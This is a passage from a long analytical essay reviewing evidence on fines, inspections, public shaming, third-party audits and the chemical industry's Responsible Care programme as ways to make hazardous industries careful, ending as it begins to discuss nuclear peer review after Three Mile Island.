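The effect varies widely around this average, however. If effects follow a normal curve with the variation that Balliet and colleagues estimated, punishment would reduce cooperation in roughly one setting in eleven. The clearest example comes from Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter, who ran one version of the game in 15 countries. The effect was 2.14 in Australia but about zero or slightly negative in Greece, Oman and Saudi Arabia, where many players punished generous contributors as well as free riders. Penalties seem to need some agreement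 about who deserves them. Balliet and colleagues also warn that their figures measure cooperation, not efficiency, so a penalty can count as effective even if it costs more than it brings in, as Ostrom's fines did when players could not talk.

### When a small fine is worse than none

Tenbrunsel and Messick (1999), in *Sanctioning systems, decision frames, and cooperation*, looked for crowding out in a setting close to industrial self-regulation. Participants imagined they were manufacturers whose industry had agreed to limit its toxic emissions. In two studies, those who faced a weak sanction for breaking the agreement cooperated less than those who faced none, by 0.43 and 0.67 standard deviations according to Balliet and colleagues' calculations. The second study also suggested that the sanction reduced cooperation by leading people to see the decision as a business one rather than an ethical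 one.

This evidence is suggestive but limited. The two studies had 84 and 56 participants, who made hypothetical choices and earned nothing from them. A third study, with 90 participants, found one positive and one negative difference from the no-sanction group, neither clearly distinguishable from zero.

The best-known evidence comes from a field experiment, Gneezy and Rustichini's *A Fine is a Price* (2000), which followed ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, for 20 weeks. After four weeks, six centres chosen at random began to fine parents who came more than ten minutes late. The fine was 10 shekels, then less than $3, and the monthly fee was 1,400 shekels. These six centres averaged 8 late pick-ups a week each before the fine, 16 while it was in force, and 19 in the four weeks after they dropped it. Over the same three periods, the four centres without a fine averaged 10, 9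 and 8.

Gneezy and Rustichini offer two explanations and could not rule out either. One is crowding out, in which parents may have come to see lateness as a service they could buy, and kept seeing it that way after the fine was removed. The other is that parents may have held back at first because they did not know what the centre would do if they were often late. It might have expelled the child, for example. They then learned from the 10-shekel fine that the penalty was mild. In that case, the fine weakened deterrence without changing parents' sense of obligation. The difference matters for hazardous industries because a regulator who publishes a low scale of penalties could weaken deterrence in the same way, even among firms that never felt a moral obligation to comply.

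A reader's comment under *Freakonomics asks why is there so much fraud in academia* (2024), a post on a statistics blog, objects that the weekly counts of late pick-ups vary widely and that four weeks is a short baseline. One centre did record 35 late pick-ups in one week and 10 in the next. But lateness rose more at each of the six centres with a fine than at any of the four without. If the fine had made no difference, a split this clean would occur by chance only once in 210 times, so noise is a poor explanation. The greater weakness is that all ten centres were in one part of one city. The same reader concludes that fining the parents of children at Israeli nurseries looks like a bad idea, and the study alone does not support a much broader claim.

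*La construction d'une sanction* (Deschamps and Pénin, 2014) reports the opposite result to Haifa's in Asnières-sur-Seine, a town near Paris that began fining late parents at its 32 children's centres in January 2013. Late pick-ups fell by 40 per cent, from about 159 a month in 2012 to 96 in 2013. The town had brought parents into a working group before it set the fine, and it justified the fine by the trouble that lateness caused staff, not by the money. The fine rose with the length of the delay and the parents' income, and the town could exclude a child as a last resort. Deschamps and Pénin attribute the difference from Haifa to all of these features. They may be right, but comparing one year with the next in a single town cannot show which feature mattered, or whether lateness would have fallen anyway.

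Later tests have mostly failed to find that fines backfire on average. In an online survey describing the Haifa situation, respondents said that a fine would make them more punctual, and showed little sign of losing their social motives. But people may misjudge what they would do. Kornhauser, Lu and Tontrup (2019), in *Testing a Fine is a Price in the Lab*, observed behaviour instead. They paid participants in advance for a tedious job, and anyone who didn't do it left extra work for a partner. Some contracts set no fine for this, some a low fine and some a fine in proportion to the extra work. Any fine went to the partner. Average performance was the same under all three types of contract.

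That average combined two opposite reactions. When there was a fine, participants who tended to care about others did less of the work, while the more selfish ones did more. Kornhauser and colleagues then sent the fine to the experimenter instead of the partner, so that it no longer looked like a payment for the inconvenience, and the caring participants complied more. This suggests a difference between enforceable interests and coercion that the economic theory leaves out. A firm may more easily see damages than a regulator's fine as the price of doing harm, because damages go to the victim and the fine goes to the treasury.

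It would be unwise to base much policy on this, because another experiment had a different result. *Fee vs Fine* let participants take money and charged some of them beforehand, as a fee, and others the same amount afterwards, as a fine. The fee reduced the total taken, and the fine had no significant effect overall. Here too, some people took more because of the penalty while others stopped taking. Crowding out therefore seems to happen with some people and some penalties, but it is not a general effect of fines.

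### Does reading a code of ethics help?

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional computing society, publishes a code of ethics that includes avoiding harm and respecting privacy. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill tested the code's influence in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (2018). They gave 11 short workplace dilemmas to 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers, and told some of them to consider the code in their answers. They observed no effect on these participants' answers compared with those of a control group.

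A null result with 168 people does not rule out a small effect. If the groups were equal in size, the experiment had a good chance of detecting a difference on any single dilemma only if that difference was at least about 0.4 standard deviations. The participants were also describing what they would do, without pressure from a deadline or a manager. Still, if the code made a large difference to how developers reason, the experiment should have detected it, because participants had nothing to lose by choosing the ethical option.

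The result resembles Moir's, where telling players the best joint strategy did not change their behaviour for long. Telling developers what their profession recommends did not change their answers either. Ostrom's players did change their behaviour after making an agreement with one another. The ACM experiment is therefore good evidence against expecting results from handing people a code, but it did not test a code that colleagues write together and hold each other to, or the slower cultural effect that Seger expects. It also predates the present race among AI laboratories, whose staff face dilemmas with far more money at stake.

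### From small games to rare disasters

Laboratory games can refute sweeping claims. They have shown that unenforced promises sometimes bind people and that a penalty can leave a group worse off. They are much less useful for estimating how a company would respond to a given fine or pledge. *The Drama of the Commons* (2002) reports that critics in the 1970s were already complaining that the early experiments revealed little about behaviour outside the laboratory.

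Researchers can partly fix this by recruiting different players. In *Collective versus Random Fining* (2004), managers of Costa Rican coffee mills, which pollute the rivers they share, played the same pollution game as students. Higher stakes are harder to arrange, and nobody can extrapolate from stakes of 25 tokens to a market worth billions.

Companies also differ from people because a manager who makes a promise may be overruled by the board or replaced, whereas a player decides alone whether to keep one. On the other hand, companies have witnesses, such as an engineer who might report a fault, and there was no one like this in Ostrom's game or the day-care centres. Chui and Grieder (2019) point out that most research on sanctions has considered only one party, although real wrongdoing also involves victims and observers.

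The rarity of real accidents is a more serious problem. When Ostrom's players overused the resource, everyone's earnings fell in the same round, and the group could complain at once. A utility that skips maintenance may see no harm for decades, and its managers may conclude that the maintenance was unnecessary. Even the AI race experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han used far higher risks than such a utility faces. These experiments provide little evidence about whether people keep a promise when breaking it almost never has visible consequences.

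The games also leave out bystanders, since everyone who suffers from overuse is a player with a say in the agreement. Suppose a precaution costs one of the five firms 10, saves all five a total of 8 and saves the neighbours 100. If the firms talk freely, trust each other completely and keep every promise, they will agree to skip it.

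## Field trials of inspections, audits and publicity

The neighbours in that example need an outsider to insist on the precaution, usually a government inspector. Ordinary records don't reliably show whether inspectors make workplaces safer. Agencies send many of them to places where a worker has complained or someone has been badly hurt, so inspected workplaces tend to have worse records than others, and a simple comparison would suggest that inspections cause accidents. Comparing each workplace with its own past makes inspections look more effective than they are, because a firm that has just had an unusually bad year will probably have a better one next, whether or not an inspector comes. A few researchers have avoided both errors by studying cases in which chance, or something close to it, decided which firms the authorities would inspect, audit or name in public.

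### Inspections by lottery

California's workplace safety agency picked some of its inspections at random. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, compared 409 of these workplaces with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not picked. Injury rates at the inspected workplaces fell by 9.4 per cent relative to the second group, and the cost of injuries fell by 26 per cent. These estimates are imprecise because the study covered so few workplaces. The 95 per cent confidence intervals run from about 2 to 18 per cent for injuries and from about 8 to 51 per cent for costs.

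Levine and colleagues found no evidence that inspected employers lost staff, sales or creditworthiness, or that more of them closed, although opponents of workplace regulation often say that it destroys jobs. In testimony to Congress, Levine (2012) said that the inspections save employers billions of dollars a year. If that is right, many employers already had a financial reason to be more careful but did not act on it until an inspector arrived, which counts against the view that injury costs alone keep firms careful. But the 26 per cent saving is in workers' compensation costs and leaves out what employers spent on repairs, so the precautions may have saved them less overall than that figure suggests.

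The same three researchers later studied a much larger lottery and found a smaller effect. The federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) used the lottery to choose which workplaces to inspect from a group whose injury rates were mostly two to four times the national average. The sample covered 13,251 workplaces between 2001 and 2010. According to *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*, a summary by Arnold Ventures, the foundation that supported the research, the chosen workplaces had 3 per cent fewer serious injuries over four years than those not chosen. OSHA inspected only about 80 per cent of the workplaces it chose, and the estimated reduction at those was 4 per cent, or 0.8 injuries per inspection. If inspections had no effect, a difference this large would arise by chance about 7 per cent of the time, so the result just misses the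 usual standard of statistical significance.

The 4 per cent estimate may be somewhat too low, because OSHA also inspected 24 per cent of the comparison workplaces within the next three years. It falls within the California result's margin of error, but the federal trial was about sixteen times as large and is the better guide to the size of the benefit, which appears modest. Inspections can still be worth paying for. Each one cost OSHA about $3,400 and prevented 0.8 serious injuries, so the agency spent about $4,250 per serious injury prevented, not counting employers' own spending.

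The effect of inspections on injuries may depend largely on whether they lead to penalties. Tompa, Kalcevich and colleagues (2016), in *A systematic literature review of the effectiveness of occupational health and safety*, screened nearly 12,000 citations from 1990 to mid-2013 and kept 43 studies. They found strong evidence that inspections with penalties reduce injuries, and weaker evidence that inspections without penalties have no effect. An earlier review led by Tompa found that introducing safety regulations had no clear effect on injuries, while penalties for breaking them did.

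Becker's theory predicts this, since a firm that expects no penalty has no reason to fear an inspector. But inspectors penalise the employers they catch breaking the rules, who have the most room to improve, while many visits that end without a penalty are to employers who were already careful. Part of the difference is therefore probably a selection effect. Mischke, Verbeek and colleagues, in *Occupational safety and health enforcement tools for preventing occupational diseases and injuries*, thought it unclear how effectively inspections in general reduce injuries and disease, and called for randomised trials.

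### Naming one offender to warn the rest

OSHA and its state counterparts made about 75,000 inspections in 2016 and reached less than 1 per cent of the workplaces they regulate, according to a draft of *Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson, 2017). In an article from the Institute for Work & Health, a Canadian research centre, Tompa suggests that regulators could deter more employers by publicly naming those that do not comply.

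In May 2009, OSHA headquarters told regional offices to issue a press release whenever an inspection led to penalties of at least $40,000, or $45,000 in some regions. The releases described the violations and went to local newspapers and trade journals. OSHA never announced the cutoff publicly, so employers could not deliberately keep their penalties just below it. A workplace with penalties of $39,000 is probably much like one with penalties of $41,000, but the second was far more likely to appear in the local paper. Johnson could therefore treat press releases near the cutoff almost as if OSHA had assigned them at random, and look at what its inspectors later found at other nearby workplaces in the same industry.

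After an OSHA press release, inspectors found 73 per cent fewer violations at similar workplaces within five kilometres, about 36 per cent fewer within ten and about 30 per cent fewer within fifty, according to Insurance Journal's *How Shaming Works to Improve Workplace Safety* (2020). These workplaces also had fewer serious accidents. In the published paper, Johnson (2020) estimates that OSHA would need 210 additional inspections to improve compliance as much as one press release does.

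A press release can match 210 inspections mainly because it reaches many employers at once. Johnson (2022) estimates that workplaces within fifty kilometres improve about 75 per cent as much as they would if each were inspected. At that rate, about 280 workplaces would together improve as much as they would from 210 inspections. The total depends heavily on how far the effect extends and how many workplaces lie within that distance, and Johnson's 2017 draft gave a conservative figure of at least 40 inspections. Even at 40, publicity would be a very cheap way to deter violations.

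Johnson also asked why employers responded. After a press release about a neighbour, workplaces improved a great deal in areas with strong unions, whether or not they had a union themselves, but did not improve at all in areas with weak unions. Johnson argues that bad publicity helps workers to demand safer conditions or higher pay, and that employers take precautions to avoid those demands. If managers had acted out of shame, or because the newspaper alerted them to a hazard they wanted to fix, the strength of local unions should have mattered much less. The result therefore favours enforceable interests over shared principles as the explanation, though areas with strong unions may differ from others in ways that Johnson could not measure.

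Publicity may also become less effective as the institutions that support it weaken. Its effect was larger where local newspapers were strong, and the American Economic Association's *Regulation by shaming* (2020) points out that both unions and local news outlets have been in decline. Press releases cannot replace inspectors either, because OSHA had to find the violations and impose a penalty before it had anything to publicise.

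### Auditors who work for the firms they audit

Governments short of inspectors often rely on private auditors. The Indian state of Gujarat has done so since 1996, when its High Court ordered plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant chooses and pays an auditor, who visits in three seasons of the year, measures the plant's pollution and sends a report to the plant and to the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

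The court had foreseen the conflict of interest. An audit team could audit at most fifteen plants a year, an audit firm could not serve the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could decertify an auditor for an inaccurate report. These safeguards failed. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) found that plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while an honest audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. Many auditors were evidently reporting readings they had never taken.

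To check the auditors' reports, the researchers had engineering colleges measure the same pollutants at the same plants. Auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulate matter, a harmful air pollutant, but the colleges found that 59 per cent did. Auditors also placed 73 per cent of plants between 75 and 100 per cent of the limit, while the colleges found only 19 per cent in that range. Some of those plants were much cleaner than reported, probably because auditors found it cheaper to make up a passing figure than to measure the real one.

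Duflo and colleagues then worked with the regulator to change the system for about half of 473 plants, selected at random. They randomly assigned an auditor to each of these plants so that it could not choose a lenient one. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to do the work properly and make a small profit. The colleges rechecked a random fifth of the readings on unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the least accurate quarter of auditors received 35,000 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the most accurate half 52,500.

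Under the old system, 29 per cent of readings falsely showed a plant to be within the limit. The reform cut such false reports by about 80 per cent. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come from attracting more honest auditors. This is some of the clearest evidence that a bad incentive can override professional standards. The auditors had the same training and the same duty to report accurately at every plant, but many did so only where they had nothing to gain by lying.

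About six months after the last audits, plants in the new system were also polluting less than the others, by 0.21 standard deviations. Nearly all of the reduction was in water pollution, and it came from the dirtiest plants. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the difference, and capping the highest readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14. The researchers had good reason to think those readings were genuine, because the plants had records of violations.

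The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed. The reason is how the regulator punished violations. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in under 10 per cent of cases where a plant exceeded the limit by less than half, but in more than 70 per cent of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit. An honest report therefore put only the worst polluters at serious risk of punishment, and they were the ones that cleaned up. If the regulator had never punished anyone, accurate audits would probably have produced better data but little reduction in pollution.

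Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so they cannot tell how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy began to affect pay, which suggests that the bonus helped. They believe the parts depend on one another. For example, a plant that chooses its own auditor can reward leniency with next year's contract, even if someone rechecks the readings. They tentatively put the cost of the reform at $1,300 per plant and its benefits at $7,300. But the trial lasted only two years, and over a longer period the colleges might collude with the auditors they check. The researchers also raised the money for the central fund themselves, so the trial did not test whether industry would agree to pay for it.

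Gujarat's arrangement, in which the audited party hires the auditor, is common. Duflo and colleagues knew of no audit market that works differently, and the same conflict of interest arises when chemical plants pay for third-party certification or AI companies commission their own safety audits. INPO avoids part of the problem because a plant cannot replace it with a milder reviewer. But INPO still answers to the utilities, whereas the industry in the Gujarat trial had no say over who did the checking.

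### Twice the inspections, little change

During the same years, the researchers ran a second trial in Gujarat, covering 960 heavily polluting plants. The regulator received enough resources to inspect 481 of them as often as the rules required. According to *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, a summary by J-PAL, a research centre that runs such trials, each of these plants was due one visit in the first quarter of the year and had a 66 per cent chance of another in each later quarter, or about three visits a year. The extra visits were assigned at random, so officials could not choose which plants received them.

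In the field trial reported in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018), inspections more than doubled, but plants complied only slightly more often. The paper attributes this to which plants received the extra inspections. When the regulator chose where to inspect, it concentrated on plants it suspected of being very dirty. Half of all plants received less than one inspection a year, while those it expected to be dirtiest might receive ten. The extra inspections were assigned at random and found fewer extreme violators. Since the regulator rarely took severe action against other plants, most of these inspections carried little threat.

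Duflo and colleagues used the trial to model how the regulator chooses which plants to inspect. They estimate that inspecting plants the regulator chooses reduces pollution three times as much as the same number of random inspections. This estimate comes from simulations, not from a direct comparison of two groups of plants, so it depends on the model being roughly right. They also found that the regulator had poor information about which plants were polluting, and that better monitoring would reduce emissions further.

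People who fear regulatory capture often want fixed rules, because an official who can choose whom to inspect can also choose to leave a friend alone. In Gujarat, removing that choice wasted much of the extra effort. This supports trusting inspectors' judgement, but the evidence comes from one agency, and a more corrupt one might have used its discretion to protect the worst plants. The American lotteries are consistent with the result, because OSHA drew its lottery from workplaces that already had high injury rates, so chance only decided which of the likely offenders to visit first.

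### Common injuries and rare disasters

Researchers could run these trials because injuries and pollution are common and recorded. Even so, 13,251 workplaces were not quite enough to establish a 4 per cent effect. If serious reactor accidents happen once in 10,000 years of reactor operation, a trial would need more than 450,000 years of operation in each of its two groups to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a reform that halved the rate. The 94 American reactors would take about ten thousand years to accumulate the total for both groups.

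Evidence from everyday harms applies to disasters only where the same precautions prevent both. Guardrails, for example, prevent falls but do not keep a reactor vessel from corroding. In the Gujarat audits, the worst plants improved most. If disasters come mainly from the worst operators, enforcement may therefore prevent more of them than its average effect suggests. However, the Gujarat regulator could identify the worst plants by measuring the pollution from their pipes and chimneys. A regulator of reactors or AI systems needs a comparable sign of danger before an accident to know which operators to threaten.

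The trials also don't measure the effect of the law itself, because every workplace in them was already subject to safety or pollution rules. An employer in California's comparison group knew that an inspector might come the following year, and may have kept its machines guarded for that reason, to hold down its insurance premiums, or because its managers did not want anyone hurt. Both groups had these motives, so comparing them shows only the effect of one more inspection. A small effect could mean that the law was already preventing most injuries, or that inspections don't matter much. To learn how careful firms would be on principle alone, a researcher would have to exempt some of them from the law at random, and no government is likely to agree to that for a nuclear reactor.

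## Statistical studies of self-regulation in the chemical industry

Firms decide whether to join an industry's own safety code, so researchers cannot assign them to it at random. Researchers have to compare members with non-members and try to correct for selection effects. They have done this most thoroughly for Responsible Care, the code that American chemical makers adopted after the December 1984 disaster in Bhopal, India, where a toxic gas leak from a Union Carbide plant killed between 3,000 and 10,000 people.

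### What members promised

The leak damaged companies that had nothing to do with it. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) reports that the share of the public with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30 per cent in 1980 to 14 per cent in 1990. Apart from people who lived within a few miles of a plant, the public did not distinguish one chemical company from another. The industry's main trade association, then called the Chemical Manufacturers Association, responded with Responsible Care, which its members ratified in October 1989. Firms had to adopt it to stay in the association.

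Responsible Care had ten guiding principles, such as making health, safety and the environment a priority in planning new products, and reporting hazards promptly to officials and the public. Six more detailed codes listed over 100 management practices covering pollution, process safety, employees' health, distribution, customers' use of products, and relations with the surrounding community. The codes specified procedures but not levels of performance. For example, a firm had to work towards an "ongoing reduction" of its waste, but it chose its own target, and King and Lenox point out that it could comply by using less paper in its offices.

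Each firm assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the report. Unlike INPO, the association did not send anyone to check. Its stated policy was to expel firms that persistently ignored the code, but it had never done so. One board member described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The main pressure came from meetings at which executives could embarrass a colleague whose firm was behind. From 1996 a firm could volunteer for a review by its peers, but the reviewers looked only at whether it had suitable management systems (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013, *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*). They did not measure emissions or look for breaches of the law.

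Some members neglected even the undemanding parts of the code. It required them to make their safety and environmental policies public, so in 1992 a campaign group phoned 192 member plants and asked nine questions about those policies. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2014), in *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*, report that 58 per cent responded, and that only 17 per cent of those, or about 19 plants, answered every question. Gunningham (1994), in *Policing Pollution*, argued that the programme suffered from collective action problems and that a different kind of regulation would work better.

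Responsible Care is therefore a good test of what shared principles achieve with very little enforcement. The test is imperfect because environmental and safety laws applied to both members and non-members.

### Pollution at members' plants

Since 1987, American manufacturers that handle more than a set amount of certain toxic chemicals have had to report their releases to the Environmental Protection Agency. King and Lenox used ten years of these reports from 3,606 chemical plants. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counts as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then estimated what a plant of each size and branch of the industry would normally emit each year, and scored plants by how far they were above or below that estimate. A firm improves on this measure only if its plants become cleaner relative to similar plants.

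The firms that joined were dirtier than comparable non-members and did more of their business in the dirtier branches of the industry. They were also larger, better known and more dependent on chemicals, which fits Olson's argument about members with a large stake. King and Lenox suggest that dirty firms also joined because membership made them look much like everyone else, which helped protect them from activists, lawsuits and regulators.

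From 1990 to 1996, members improved more slowly than non-members. The gap was small, about a ninth of a standard deviation in firms' yearly improvement, but statistically significant. It was no longer significant when King and Lenox controlled for each firm's fixed characteristics, though that method estimates the programme's effect only from the few firms that joined or left during the period.

King and Lenox also compared the years before and after Responsible Care began. Until 1990 the association's members had been cutting their emissions about as fast as other firms. After that, the average non-member's yearly reduction rose by about 11 percentage points and the average member's by only about 2. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have helped to clean up non-members by drawing public attention to them. If so, the benefit came from outside pressure on firms that had made no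 commitments. Alternatively, members may have reported their emissions more accurately, which would have made them look dirtier by comparison.

The industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the decade, so an association that reported only its members' progress could have presented the code as a major success. That progress was unimpressive compared with that of non-members.

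The economists Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger doubted that King and Lenox had fully dealt with the selection effect. If firms joined because they found pollution hard to reduce, their slow progress might reflect that difficulty and not the programme. To separate the two, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, an early version of their study, they looked for what statisticians call an instrument, something that would make a firm more likely to join without directly affecting pollution at the plant being studied. Suppose political pressure over a plant in New Jersey leads Dow Chemical to join. Dow's plant in Louisiana then becomes a member too, although nothing in Louisiana has changed. If plants enrolled in this way become cleaner than similar plants outside the programme, membership is the likely cause.

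*Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) covers 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. It estimates that membership in Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation programme, raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 per cent compared with equivalent non-member plants. Pollution across all the plants was falling by about 4 per cent a year, so the increase was equivalent to nearly four years of that decline.

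The exact size of the increase is uncertain. The early version covered fewer plants and found that pollution relative to plant size rose by 7 to 9 per cent, and only in some analyses. But neither version found that membership reduced pollution on average. The estimates would be biased if cleaner technology spread from a firm's plants in New Jersey to its plants in Louisiana, but that would make membership look better than it was, so it cannot explain the increase.

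### A different result for accidents

The same two economists, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, then studied accidents and found that Responsible Care seemed to reduce them. In *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, they followed 2,963 plants over the same years and counted 304 accidents that killed at least one person or put three in hospital. Member plants had more accidents than the others, 1.59 per 100 plants a year compared with 1.12, but they may have been riskier to begin with, so the economists again needed an instrument.

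To estimate Responsible Care's effect on accidents, they used the share of a firm's toxic releases that consisted of legally defined "hazardous air pollutants". Federal rules required firms to cut these pollutants whether or not they joined the programme. A firm with a large share of them already had to pay for much of what the programme's pollution code required, so it could join at little extra cost and gain good publicity. The equipment that burns or absorbs these pollutants before they leave a plant does little to prevent falls or burst vessels. The share should therefore be related to accidents only through membership. If the equipment also prevented some accidents, the method would wrongly credit the programme with preventing them.

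The results for member plants, in accidents per 100 plants a year, were as follows:

| Type of accident | Estimate without membership | Estimate with membership | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 4.31 | 1.32 | −2.99 |
| Involving process safety or a breach of rules related to the code | 6.70 | 0.95 | −5.75 |
| Fatal | 1.10 | 0.50 | −0.60 |

The first row shows the main result, a fall of 69 per cent. If membership made no difference, chance would produce an estimate at least this far from zero about 6 per cent of the time, so the result narrowly misses the usual standard of statistical significance. The estimate for fatal accidents could easily be due to chance.

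The accidents in the table's second row are a subset of those in the first, yet the estimates without membership are 6.70 for the subset and only 4.31 for all accidents. At least one of these estimates must be wrong by a wide margin, which is a good reason not to take the 69 per cent reduction literally. The economists also matched member plants with similar non-member plants and found a reduction of only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants a year, less than a quarter as large. Matching corrects only for differences that researchers can measure, so it may understate the benefit if members' plants were riskier in ways that the data missed. Responsible Care may well have prevented some accidents in the 1990s, but there is little reason to be confident that it prevented two-thirds of them.

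### Why firms might keep half a promise

If both results are right, members kept their promise on accidents but broke the one on pollution. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran explain the difference by how much the firm gained from keeping each promise. Fewer accidents meant lower liability and insurance costs, and a firm could often prevent them cheaply by getting senior managers to focus on safety. Workers carried out the safety changes because they didn't want to be hurt. Reducing pollution often required new equipment or a redesigned process, and it might earn a firm nothing, because the law did not restrict several of the pollutants that firms had to report.

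This seems to strongly support enforceable interests. The same chief executives made both promises in the same document, so a difference in professed principles cannot explain why they kept only one.

But non-members had to pay for liability and insurance too. If those costs were enough to make a firm careful, joining Responsible Care should have made no difference to accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran think the programme must have drawn managers' attention to safety. A chief executive who has to sign a safety report and then discuss it with rivals at a regional meeting is more likely to ask what is in it. The Californian employers that Levine and colleagues studied seem to have needed a similar prompt from an inspector. On this view, a code can help firms act on an interest they already have but cannot substitute for it.

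A defender of principles could argue that managers care more about an employee they might have to visit in hospital than about a slightly higher risk of cancer among strangers downwind. Conscience would then produce the same pattern as insurance premiums. Telling the two explanations apart would require comparing accidents that were expensive for firms with equally harmful ones that were cheap for them, and neither study does this. The economists also proposed their explanation after seeing the results, and one half of the contrast it has to explain is barely significant.

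Even if the explanation is right, it may not apply to disasters. A chemical company can pay for an accident that puts three workers in hospital, but perhaps not for one on the scale of Bhopal.

### Later years and outside certification

If membership improved safety, the benefit did not last. Li and colleagues fitted a similar model to data from 1995 to 2010 and found that membership had no effect on accidents. They suggest that the programme helped only in its early years, or that the rest of the industry caught up. The law may have helped other firms catch up. Vidovic and colleagues cite an estimate that laws and regulations required 13 per cent of the programme's original activities in 1988 and 75 per cent by 2002. If the law did have this effect, Responsible Care was for a few years an early version of regulation that later applied to the whole industry.

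The original result may also have been a fluke, or the instrument may have been a poor one. In an appendix to *The Effects of Third Party Certification on Voluntary Self-Regulation of Accidents*, Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2017) report that a high share of hazardous air pollutants made a firm less likely to join in the later data, whereas it had made a firm more likely to join in the original study. They had expected this reversal, reasoning that a firm already paying for compulsory equipment would not want the extra cost of a voluntary programme. An instrument only has to predict membership, in either direction, and firms' incentives may have changed as the pollution rules took effect. Still, the original argument is less convincing when the opposite one sounds about as plausible.

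By 2002 the association had accepted that the programme needed to change. It made certification by independent, accredited auditors compulsory from 2005 and required every member to complete a first round by the end of 2007. King and Lenox had made a similar suggestion, that self-regulation might need penalties imposed by "informed outsiders".

Third-party certification made no detectable difference to emissions or accidents. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared emissions at 821 member and non-member plants before and after certification was introduced. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) made the same comparison for accidents at 1,136 plants.

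The accident result is weak evidence that certification failed, because serious accidents were so rare. In their 2014 paper, Li and colleagues had data on only 150 accidents over sixteen years. Members averaged about 0.8 accidents per 100 plants a year, and the margin of error on the effect of certification ran from roughly 0.4 fewer to 0.6 more, so certification could have halved accidents without the study detecting it.

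Li and colleagues suggest, more optimistically, that members were already following the safety rules out of self-interest, so certification could add nothing. That cannot explain the result for pollution, where members had plenty of room to improve. A likelier reason is that the auditors checked whether a firm had a system for setting environmental goals and working towards them, but let the firm choose the goals. Gujarat's reformed auditors, by contrast, measured the pollution itself.

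The 2014 paper also found that plants which had paid safety penalties had fewer accidents the next year. A $10,000 penalty was associated with about 0.34 fewer accidents per 100 plants, which is half the average rate. Some of this apparent effect is probably a return to normal after a bad year, because accidents can prompt the inspections that lead to penalties. If the penalties caused the whole drop, modest fines would be far more effective than the code or its auditors.

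### What one firm's accident costs its rivals

Barnett and King used share prices to find a possible reason why firms kept paying for Responsible Care even if it did so little about pollution. They studied 92 accidents at American chemical plants and refineries between 1980 and 2000, excluding Bhopal, and the share prices of 735 firms with chemical operations. For each accident, they compared a firm's share price five days later with the price expected from movements in the overall market.

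Over the two decades, an average accident, which injured three or four employees, cost the firm responsible about 1.4 per cent of its market value. If an employee died, the firm lost a further 2.6 per cent. Before Bhopal, an average accident also took about 0.3 per cent off the value of other firms in the same branch of the industry. Between Bhopal and the start of Responsible Care, this loss rose to about 1.1 per cent, which was close to the average loss from a firm's own accident. The industry's collective reputation therefore had a substantial effect on firms' value, and executives who said that they were all in it together were largely right.

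After 1989, the loss in rivals' share value after an accident became negligible. Barnett and King tested whether investors were simply forgetting Bhopal and found no sign that the effect faded with time. The change also applied only to accidents at member firms, which makes it harder to attribute to new laws or a general shift in mood. But after such an accident, non-members' shares were protected just as well as members' were. Investors evidently did not treat membership as a sign that a company was safer, and firms that stayed out could free ride on the reassurance that members paid for.

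Barnett and King think the reassurance came from better communication. Members gave thousands of plant tours, and the association spent millions on advertising and improved the emergency service that supplied information after an accident. One city manager who toured an Exxon plant reported losing old fears about it. Investors may also have noticed a real improvement in safety, of the kind that Finger and Gamper-Rabindran estimate. Share prices alone cannot show whether firms gained their reputation by being careful or by advertising.

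King and Lenox had already pointed out why this is a problem for self-regulation that rests on reputation. Fishermen who take too many fish have fewer to catch, whatever anyone thinks of them. Chemical firms that pollute too much suffer mainly if the public finds out and reacts, so their association can protect them by changing what the public believes. When it succeeds, firms also have less reason to police one another. Within a few years of 1988, chemical companies had much less financial reason to worry about how carefully their rivals ran their plants.

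## Peer review among American nuclear operators

American nuclear utilities also share a reputation, but unlike the chemical makers of the 1990s, they inspect one another's plants. They began doing so after the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979. A relief valve stuck open on one of the plant's two reactors and let cooling water escape. Misleading instruments led the operators to cut back the emergency cooling, and about half of the core melted, though very little radiation got out. Operators at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio had made a similar mistake eighteen months earlier without serious consequences, but nobody had passed the lesson on to the crew at Three Mile Island.

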